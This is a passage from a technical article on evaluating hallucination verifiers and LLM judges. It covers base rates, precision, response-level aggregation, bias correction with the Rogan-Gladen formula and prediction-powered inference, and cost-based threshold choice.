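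The first list also contained no dates without an announcement, so it could not reveal a high false alarm rate. A test with only a few true claims gives a rough estimate of that rate. Suppose a verifier has 70% recall and flags one of 100 true claims. The measured false alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At a base rate of 1%, precision could then be from about 12% to 97%. A test meant to predict precision on rare errors needs many true claims as well as enough false ones.

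### Better generators, less reliable flags

When a generator improves, fewer of its claims are false, and the precision of an unchanged verifier falls. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an early study by Walters and Wilder (2023), in which GPT-3.5 made up 55% of the references it gave on 42 topics and GPT-4 made up 18%. Both models are long obsolete, but the size of the drop makes them a useful example.

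A verifier with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would have a precision of 90% on the references from GPT-3.5 and 61% on those from GPT-4. Only 7% of the references it accepted from GPT-4 would be made up, compared with 29% of those from GPT-3.5. But a larger share of its flags on GPT-4's references would be wrong, so a reader might conclude that the verifier had got worse.

The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer of the errors made by stronger generators, which suggests that this assumption is often wrong. If recall on GPT-4's references were only 35%, precision would fall to 43%.

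The base rate can also rise. In the biomedical audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. When errors are this rare, making them ten times as common raises an unchanged verifier's precision almost tenfold.

### When the error rates change too

By definition, recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, but they can differ between sets of claims, as FacTool's verdicts on the new Llama 2 and GPT-4 answers show. On the three labeled sets, FacTool with GPT-3.5 flagged 54% to 84% of the false claims and 26% to 41% of the true ones. The share of all claims that a verifier flags always lies between its false alarm rate and its recall. With those error rates, FacTool should have flagged at least 26% of the claims in the new answers, whatever the base rate, but it flagged 6% to 11%.

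If most of the claims in the new answers were true, FacTool's false alarm rate there must have been much lower than on the labeled sets. The claims in the new answers may have been simpler, or the true ones easier to confirm. Either way, a prediction of FacTool's precision on the new answers based on the published error rates would have been badly wrong.

Most models flag recent papers too often, which lowers their precision. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% on the main set to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would fall from 4.0% to 2.5%, even though its recall was higher on the newer set.

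Error rates can change even when the claims, the prompt and the model's name stay the same. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026. Its recall rose from 75% to 91% and its false alarm rate from 7% to 15%, which they attribute to changes in the online service that runs the model. F1 on the test set rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but precision at a base rate of 2% would have fallen from about 18% to 11%.

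## From single claims to whole responses

A system that checks answers before readers see them has to judge each answer as a whole. Testing that judgment requires a response-level label, which records whether the whole response passes. Most researchers fail a response if any claim in it is false or unsupported. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label each sentence of an answer, then gave the answer the strictest of those labels, a method they call standard practice. Pandit and colleagues count a math solution as wrong if any step is wrong.

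*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot's answer about a free trial, which makes five claims. The company's documents support two of them, including the length of the trial, and contradict two others, including that users don't need to verify their identity. They don't mention the fifth, which promises priority email support. Any one of the last three claims would be enough to fail the answer.

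The strict rule ignores how much of a response is wrong. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on Arabic questions, that an answer about Islam can be right on the main point but give the wrong verse number. But response-level labels work for many kinds of text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose them for *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that includes summaries, code and tool use, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across such different tasks.

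To reach a verdict on a whole response, a verifier can judge each claim and combine the verdicts, or judge the whole text at once. Combining verdicts has a drawback that grows with the number of claims.

### The arithmetic for 20 claims

Suppose every response contains 20 claims, 5% of all claims are false, and the claims are independent, so that one false claim makes another no more or less likely. The share of responses with at least one false claim is then

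$$1 - (1-b)^n = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

where $b$ is the base rate and $n$ the number of claims. A generator that gets 95% of its claims right would fail on almost two thirds of its responses.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the verifier's errors are also independent, a response with $k$ false claims among $n$ gets at least one flag with probability

$$1 - (1-R)^k(1-A)^{n-k}$$

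where $R$ is recall and $A$ the false alarm rate per claim. The table applies this to verifiers with 70% recall. The first row is the example verifier used throughout.

| False alarm rate per claim | Flawless responses flagged | Responses with one false claim flagged | Chance of flagging the false claim itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| 5% | 64% | 89% | 70% |
| 1% | 18% | 75% | 70% |

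To flag no more than 10% of flawless responses, a verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim. The search pipelines that Zheng and colleagues tested flagged an estimated 11% to 19% of supported claims.

If 5% of claims are false, the example verifier would flag 94% of all responses. It would catch 97% of the responses that contain a false claim, but only 66% of its flags would be right, barely above the 64% of all responses that contain one. Its balanced accuracy would fall from 80% on single claims to 55% on whole responses. Of the 6% of responses that passed, 29% would still contain a false claim.

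### Flagging the right claim

Response-level recall can make a verifier look much better at finding errors than it is. The example verifier flags 96% of responses that have one false claim, but it flags the false claim itself in only 70% of them. In another 26% of these responses, it flags only true claims. A verifier that never flagged a false claim but flagged true claims at the same rate would still flag 86% of these responses.

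A better test would also report how often the verifier flags at least one false claim, alongside the share of flawless responses it flags.

The olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected allow a similar check, because people labeled every step. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error and 42 did not. In the table, "first error located" is the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier's first flag fell on the first wrong step. For the general-purpose models, this column is calculated from the published scores.

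| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Wrong solutions flagged | First error located | Flawless solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 94% | 68% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 91% | 51% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 80% | 51% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 59% | 24% | 2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26% | 48% | 96% | 5% | 82% |

Skywork-PRM-7B, a small model trained to score the steps of a solution, flagged a larger share of the wrong solutions than GPT-5 did. But it flagged almost half of the correct steps too, and its first flag was almost never on the first error. Its percentages seem to come from only about 90 of the solutions, 17 of them flawless, but the difference from GPT-5 is too large for the small sample to matter.

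Locating the first error in a solution is harder than flagging any wrong step, because a verifier fails if it flags a correct step before the error, or if it misses the error and flags only a later step that depends on it. Factual claims usually don't build on one another, so it makes more sense to count a flag on any false claim as correct.

### When claims are not independent

False claims tend to cluster. A generator that knows little about a subject may get several facts wrong or repeat the same mistake. In the olympiad solutions, 42% of the steps were wrong and the average solution had about nine steps. If steps had been wrong independently of one another, about 99% of solutions would have contained a wrong step, but only 79% did. Part of this clustering comes from the labeling rule, which counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong.

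False alarms can cluster too. If GPT-5's false alarms were independent, its rate of 6% per step would lead it to flag about 42% of flawless nine-step solutions, but it flagged 14%. Judging all the steps in a single call may have made its verdicts more consistent. Many of its false alarms may also have been in solutions that contained errors at other steps.

Unless false alarms are assumed to be independent, the rate per claim sets only wide limits on the share of flawless responses a verifier flags. With a 1% false alarm rate and 20 claims per response, that share could be as low as 1%, if every claim in the flagged responses were a false alarm, or as high as 20%, if no response had more than one. With a 10% rate, the range is 10% to 100%. A developer therefore needs to run the verifier on complete, flawless responses to learn how many it flags.

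Clustering means that a verifier flags fewer good responses, but it can also make bad responses harder to catch. If a response contains three false claims and the verifier has an independent 70% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. If all three depend on the same fact and the verifier has poor evidence about it, the chance could be as low as 70%. Zheng and colleagues' system judges a group of related claims from one short summary of the evidence, so a mistake in the summary could cause several wrong verdicts.

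### Missed claims and missed labels

Response-level recall drops only slightly when an extractor misses false claims. If the extractor finds 70% of false claims, the example verifier's recall on responses with one false claim among 20 falls from 96% to 93%. The drop is small because false alarms on the other 19 claims still lead the verifier to flag most of these responses.

Splitting a response into more claims raises the chance of a false alarm. If an extractor splits 20 true claims into 40 and the verifier's false alarm rate stays at 10% per claim, the share of error-free responses that get flagged rises from 88% to 99%.

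*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that prompts its extractor to copy claims word for word, so that it won't correct false ones by accident.

Labeling errors also accumulate across a response. If annotators wrongly mark 2% of true claims as false, independently of one another, about a third of flawless 20-claim responses will get the wrong label. Annotators can also miss false claims, and if they miss the only one in a response, they will label the response flawless. Yu and colleagues relabeled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a widely used dataset of answers based on supplied documents, and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels showed.

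### Judging the whole text at once

Asking a model for one verdict on the whole text avoids extracting individual claims and gives the verifier only one chance to raise a false alarm. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* raises the main objection, that the verifier can miss an isolated error surrounded by correct text.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, as a judge of whole answers from RAGTruth. It caught 86% of the answers with unsupported content, and its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 20% of the faithful ones. Suppose a verifier instead checked each claim separately and flagged an answer if any claim failed. If each answer contained 20 claims and errors were independent, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 1.1% per claim to flag the same share of faithful answers.

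*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most controlled comparison, in which the same models received the same answers and references and only the instructions changed. Zhang told the models either to split each answer into claims and check each one, or to use a list of criteria without splitting the answer. On questions from TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, the four models were right 96% to 98% of the time when they split the answer and 93% to 97% when they didn't. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four.

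Judging the whole answer worked better on two datasets where the flawed answers were incomplete. On ASQA, whose questions can have several correct answers, Zhang created the incomplete answers by leaving out half of those in the reference. The whole-answer prompt was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate there, probably because checking the claims in an answer doesn't detect omissions. Splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one worked even better. Only the TruthfulQA result bears directly on detecting falsehoods, because an omission isn't a false claim. That result is also weak evidence about finding one error among 20 claims, since a misconception usually fits in a sentence.

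Pandit and colleagues compared two prompts on longer texts. One asked for the first wrong step. The other asked for a verdict on every step, and they worked out the first error from those verdicts. Judging every step helped GPT-5 locate the first error in 68% of wrong solutions instead of 63%, and it flagged 14% of flawless solutions instead of 21%. The weaker Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient. It flagged 2% of flawless solutions instead of 12%, but located the first error in 20% of wrong solutions instead of 30%. Checking every part can therefore help a strong verifier locate more errors without adding false alarms, contrary to what the independence calculation suggests.

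The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on having evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for each part. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered macro-F1 by 0.07. Splitting too little also causes errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), verifiers tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

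### Other ways to combine verdicts

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag before a response fails. The table shows the effect for the example verifier on 20-claim responses, again assuming independent errors.

| Flags needed | Flawless responses failed | One false claim: failed | Five false claims: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2 | 61% | 78% | 99% |
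| 3 | 32% | 49% | 96% |
| 4 | 13% | 24% | 84% |

Requiring three or four flags separates flawless responses from those with many errors fairly well. It doesn't work for isolated errors, because a flawless response averages 2 flags and a response with one false claim averages 2.6.

Another option is to score a response by its share of false claims. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, uses this share as its hallucination rate. The share is useful for comparing generators, but one serious error in a long response hardly changes it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested responses in which the key information was wrong. The FActScore of these responses, meaning their share of supported claims, was only about 5% to 7% lower than that of normal responses. Checking whether any vital claim was wrong detected 75% of these responses for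 open-ended questions and almost 90% for questions with a single answer.

Severity weights give dangerous errors more influence on the score. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, had language models rate each claim in answers to veterinary questions from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating reflects the harm that would follow if the claim were wrong, whether or not it is. With $w_i$ as the rating and $v_i$ equal to 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the score is

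$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{p}(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

The exponent makes a claim rated 5 count about 50 times as much as one rated 1. Suppose an answer contains 19 claims rated 1 and a drug dose rated 5. The score is 0.28 if only the dose is unsupported and 0.99 if only one of the minor claims is unsupported, although 95% of the claims are supported in both cases.

Kartáč and colleagues also suggest flagging text only when it contains an unsupported high-risk claim. This would reduce false alarms because fewer claims could trigger a flag. If three of 20 claims were high-risk, the example verifier would flag 27% of flawless responses instead of 88%. But this rule would ignore false claims with low risk ratings, including any dangerous ones that the model underrated.

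### Comparing scores at different levels

Scores for words, sentences and whole responses can differ widely even on the same data. On the relabeled RAGTruth answers, Yu and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.845 for deciding whether an answer contained unsupported content, but only 0.475 for marking the unsupported passages.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) scored detectors on the same 6,461 outputs at two levels. It counted a sentence as hallucinated if people had marked any part of it.

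| Detector | F1 for marked passages | F1 for sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.239 | 0.484 |

All three scores are higher for sentences, and the top two detectors swap ranks. Part of the increase comes from a higher base rate, since a larger unit is more likely to contain an error. In one summarization dataset, people marked about 47% of the words, but 91% of the summaries contained at least one marked passage. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.64 for words and 0.95 for whole summaries.

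Comparing scores from different benchmarks is even less reliable. *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), argues that a score describes the benchmark as well as the detector. The score depends on the unit that people labeled, the origin of the errors, the definition of an error and the measure. A claim-level score also depends on how the system splits the text and combines the verdicts. In one of the review's examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference labels and measure use characters, words, entities or sentences.

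Response-level scores are not comparable across benchmarks either. Chen and colleagues trained a detector separately for each of several datasets. Its response-level F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model was prompted to make errors, but 0.663 on their own benchmark, where the errors arose naturally.

A fair comparison of verifiers uses the same responses and the same unit of text. Developers can combine claim verdicts into a response-level verdict, but they can't tell from a response-level verdict which claims were false. For verifiers that split text differently, Belikova and Rykov suggest assigning the claim verdicts to the original sentences and comparing those. This loses some detail about where the errors are, but it reduces the differences caused by how each verifier extracts claims.

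## Estimating a system's error rate with an imperfect verifier

A developer can estimate how often a model is wrong by running a verifier on a large sample of its claims and reporting the share the verifier flags. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, so it matches the real error rate only when the two are equal in number.

### From flag rate to error rate

With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false alarm rate $A$, the share of claims that a verifier flags is

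$$f = bR + (1-b)A = A + b(R-A)$$

The table applies this to the example verifier, with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

| Claims that are false | Claims flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.6% |
| 7.5% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |

The flag rate overestimates the error rate when fewer than 25% of claims are false and underestimates it when more are. At 25% the two rates are equal, even though 30% of flagged claims are true, because the number of true claims the verifier flags equals the number of false claims it misses.

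Solving the equation for $b$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$b = \frac{f-A}{R-A} = \frac{0.145-0.10}{0.70-0.10} = 0.075$$

A flag rate of 14.5% therefore implies that 7.5% of the claims are false, about half of what the raw figure suggests.

If the same verifier flagged only 8% of claims, the formula would give −3.3%. A share can't be negative, so either the assumed error rates are wrong for these claims or the sample is too small. When false claims are rare, chance alone can easily produce a negative estimate. If 1% of claims were false, about 30% of samples of 500 claims would have a flag rate below 10%, which would make the estimate negative.

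Impossible estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one catalog, only three human-labeled titles were missing, too few to estimate how well the judge recognized missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the corrected estimate can't be above zero, whatever the judge's recall. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero, a common safeguard, would report an error rate of zero in both cases.

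### How a lenient verifier hides differences

The difference $R-A$, called Youden's J, determines how much of a real change in quality shows up in the verifier's verdicts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, roughly as the typical judge of feedback on student programs does. Its J is 0.21. If 92.5% of one model's output is valid and 80% of another's is, the judge accepts 94.4% of the better model's items and 91.8% of the other's. The 12.5-point difference in validity shrinks to a 2.6-point difference in acceptance rate. With 500 items from each model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

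The correction divides by 0.21, which can restore the original gap but also makes the random error in the acceptance rates almost five times as large. When J is low, a developer must therefore choose between a biased estimate and a very uncertain one.

### Measuring the verifier's own error rates

The correction needs values for $R$ and $A$, which are themselves uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the verifier have judged. They put the two estimates into the Rogan-Gladen formula and calculate a confidence interval for the result. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

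$$\frac{1}{(R-A)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{b^2R(1-R)}{m_F} + \frac{(1-b)^2A(1-A)}{m_T}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of claims that only the verifier judged, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the numbers of false and true claims in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the flag rate, in recall and in the false alarm rate.

Suppose the example verifier flags 14.5% of 1,000 claims, and the calibration set contains 100 false claims and 100 true ones. The estimated error rate is 7.5%, but the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 16%. About 85% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, because most of the claims are true, so running the verifier on more claims would hardly narrow the interval.

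A better division of the labels helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind, estimating the error rates roughly, and then choosing the rest so that

$$\frac{m_F}{m_T} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{A}}$$

For the example, this gives 45 false claims and 155 true ones, and reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule is an approximation for accurate verifiers, and a plain random sample, with about 15 false claims and 185 true ones, would give a slightly lower standard error here, 4.1 points. The rule is easiest to apply when people have already labeled a large pool of claims, because nobody knows which new claims are false before checking them.

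Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used human votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct a judge's verdicts on the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The 10% was a random sample of the same data, so this was an easy test of whether the judge's error rates carry over to other comparisons.

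The correction can also make a comparison worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts ranked all six chatbots correctly in 86% of random splits, but the corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. When 40% of the data was set aside for calibration, the corrected verdicts did better than the uncorrected ones, at 75% against 61%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had the same shortage of labels, with 48 calibration examples for each of the two systems it compared, so the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

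### When human labels alone are better

A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the verifier, use the labels on randomly chosen claims, and report the share that are false. If 7.5% of claims are false, the standard error of that share is 1.9 percentage points, less than half that of the corrected estimate. With the example verifier, the corrected estimate would have the larger standard error at any base rate, even with an unlimited number of verdicts.

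Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If a verifier is equally accurate on true and false claims, its accuracy must be above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the correction does better only if between 17% and 83% of the claims are false. At 95%, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. Rare errors are therefore the hardest case, because even a low false alarm rate adds more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

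None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. In both tests, the judges predict which answer people prefer, so the results don't show how often verifiers of factual claims would be accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

The comparison above uses human labels only to measure the verifier's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them as direct evidence about the base rate. It measures how far the flag rate is from the human error rate on the labeled claims, then applies the same adjustment to the rest:

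$$\hat b_{\text{PPI}} = f_{\text{rest}} + (b_{\text{labeled}} - f_{\text{labeled}})$$

Suppose people find that 15 of 200 claims are false (7.5%), and the verifier flags 29 of the same 200 (14.5%). Its flag rate is 7 points too high. If it flags 15% of another 1,000 claims, the PPI estimate of the error rate is 15% minus 7 points, or 8%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human estimate and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the two flag rates:

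$$\hat b_{\text{PPI++}} = b_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{rest}} - f_{\text{labeled}})$$

This is the human estimate alone when $\lambda = 0$ and ordinary PPI when $\lambda = 1$. For the example verifier, the best value is about 0.28, which gives 7.6%. A developer with enough labels to choose $\lambda$ well can therefore use even a poor verifier without losing precision.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses these formulas to calculate standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 further verdicts, with 7.5% of the claims false.

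| Method | 70% recall, 10% false alarms | 95% recall, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| PPI | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI always has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that no method can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts without further assumptions. But the gain from a mediocre verifier is small. In the first column, PPI++ makes 200 labels about as informative as 240 would be without a verifier.

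These results assume that the labeled claims are a random sample of the claims being measured, and PPI estimates can be badly wrong if they are not. On a calibration set in which half the claims are false, the example verifier flags 40%, so PPI would add 10 points to any flag rate. If the verifier then flagged 14.5% of a new set of claims, PPI would estimate that 24.5% are false when the real figure is 7.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 7.5%, because the verifier's two error rates don't depend on the mix of true and false claims.

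Simulations by Lee and colleagues confirm this advantage of Rogan-Gladen, and so does *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), even though it proposes a competing method. When the share of correct answers in the calibration data was too low or too high, the competing method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed under 0.7 points. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labeled data is a fresh random sample, and Rogan-Gladen is better when it is an existing set with a different base rate.

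Other methods are designed to get more from a small number of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the base rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range that the labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random error. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

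### Correcting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues extended the same idea to all 14 of their models. Each model had judged the feedback written by every model, which gave 196 acceptance rates. Their regression models each rate with the flag-rate equation and fits 14 quality levels and 28 judge error rates. A penalty keeps the solution close to the human labels for any generator that has them.

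Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points, because nearly all the judges were lenient, which their verdicts alone couldn't reveal. With human labels for five generators, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, and the best voting rule by 2.8.

The regression's error averaged 1.2 points over six tests, each with a different generator held out, and the largest error was 2.8 points. This is less impressive than it looks because the generators were very similar, with five of the six having validity rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that the held-out generator matched the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression did better than that, but a convincing test would need generators that differ more. Labeling outputs from the five new generators also took about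 200 hours.

### Different verifiers, different error rates

Many published error rates are not corrected for the verifier's mistakes, and they depend heavily on which verifier was used. When Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same machine-written scientific answers, the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. For any one system, the rate from the strictest verifier was three to six times as high as the rate from the most lenient one.

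The SciFact results can't be used to correct these figures because the verifiers had different error rates on the machine-written answers. With the SciFact error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be negative for both AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, found a similar gap when they checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarizes discussions on Reddit. A version of MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported by the comments the tool had retrieved, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both verifiers flagged the same 8.7% of claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%.

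The real rate could lie outside that range, because both verifiers can wrongly flag the same true claim or miss the same error. Goyal and colleagues conclude that their data can't determine the real rate. They trust the ranking of topics more, since answers about finance had the highest share of flagged claims under both verifiers. But a ranking is reliable only if each verifier's error rates are similar across topics.

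The choice of verifier can matter more than the differences a study is trying to measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five training methods meant to reduce false claims. Switching the judge or the source of evidence changed the scores more than switching the training method did.

### Whether error rates carry over

A developer who calibrates a verifier on one model and uses it on another assumes that the verifier's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Jain and colleagues' regression makes this assumption for all the generators. The assumption is often wrong, since verifiers tend to catch fewer of the errors made by stronger generators.

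Suppose a developer measured the example verifier's recall as 70% on an old model, but the verifier catches only 35% of a new model's false claims. If 20% of the new model's claims are false, the verifier flags 15% of all the model's claims. Correcting that figure with the old recall gives an estimated error rate of 8.3%, less than half the true rate.

When errors are rare, a change in the false alarm rate matters more. If 5% of claims are false and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 13%, the corrected estimate is 9.8%, almost twice the true rate.

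In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives each judge's J.

| Judge and subject | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, math | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, math | 0.40 | 0.52 |
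| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In math, the differences between the two models were small enough to be due to chance. In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large had this problem too, so mistakes that Gemma 3 might share with a judge from its own family can't be the whole explanation.

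Using one model's calibration data for both models can reverse their ranking. In one of Fiedler's tests, the less accurate model ranked first with high confidence after correction. In simulations with a weak judge, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one when J differed enough between the models.

Fiedler recommends labeling some answers from every model and comparing the judge's J across them before sharing any calibration data. Sharing then saves much less labeling. A small sample may also miss a difference large enough to matter.

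The calibration must also use the same unit as the flag rate. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge's recall was about 20% for *types* of defect, but the flag rate counted individual turns in a conversation. With that recall and no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% would imply that half the turns were defective. The paper presents such figures only as a rough illustration, because a judge that recognizes one type of defect in five may catch far more or far less than a fifth of the defective turns.

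### How developers check their graders

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports a human check of the web-browsing grader used to measure hallucinations. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

An agreement rate is not enough to correct the published error rates, because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. If people marked 10% of the claims false, a grader that agreed with them on 75% of all claims could have caught every one of those false claims and flagged 35% of the total, or caught none of them and flagged 15%.

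If people miss errors that the grader finds, their labels are also a poor basis for calibration. All the methods above treat human labels as correct, so they would count those errors as false alarms and underestimate the error rate. Inspecting only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the people and the grader missed. It would be more useful for experts to check random samples of both accepted and flagged claims, then report the share of each group that is false. Together with the flag rate, these results would be enough to estimate the error rate, the grader's recall and its false alarm rate.

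## Setting the threshold and combining verifiers

Many verifiers give each claim a score, such as an estimated probability that it is false, and flag the claim if the score passes a threshold. Setting the threshold to flag more claims catches more of the false ones but also raises more false alarms. To reduce both missed false claims and false alarms at once, developers have to combine verifiers, add a second check or train a better verifier.

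### The cheapest threshold

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $c_M$ be the cost of missing a false claim and $c_A$ the cost of a false alarm. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false alarm rate $A$, the average cost per claim is

$$b(1-R)\,c_M + (1-b)A\,c_A$$

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the example verifier can also run at a stricter and a more lenient threshold. The table shows the weighted total of errors for 1,000 claims, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10.

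| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Cost, 20% false | Cost, 5% false | Cost, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 440 | 335 | 307 |
| Usual | 70% | 10% | 680 | 245 | 129 |
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 1,216 | 319 | 80 |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |

The strict threshold is cheapest when 20% of claims are false, the usual one at 5% and the lenient one at 1%. A stricter threshold pays for itself only if

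$$\frac{\text{gain in recall}}{\text{rise in false alarm rate}} > \frac{c_A}{c_M} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

At a 5% base rate, the right-hand side is 19/10, or 1.9. Moving from the lenient threshold to the usual one adds 30 points of recall and 8 points of false alarms, a ratio of 3.75, which is above 1.9, so the change is worth making. Moving from there to the strict threshold adds 20 points of each, a ratio of only 1, so that change is not worth making.

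The rule is simpler if the score is a well-calibrated probability $p$ that the claim is false. Accepting the claim then costs $p\,c_M$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_A$, so the verifier should flag it when

$$p > \frac{c_A}{c_A+c_M} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

This formula has no separate term for the base rate because $p$ already includes it. A score calibrated on a test set where half the claims are false is therefore too high for ordinary use, where false claims are less common. If the base rate is 5%, a claim with a score of 50% has a 5% probability of being false, and the verifier should accept it.

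The same rule can help an editor choose between verifiers. At a 2% base rate, Claude Opus 4.7 is a better choice than Gemini 2.5 Pro for checking references only if missing a bad reference does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. Without doing this arithmetic, Kim and colleagues similarly recommend a low false alarm rate when reviewers' time is scarce, and high recall when misses are harmful or people will filter the flags anyway. They suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option for the second case, but it is hard to justify except by its low price, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more bad references with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

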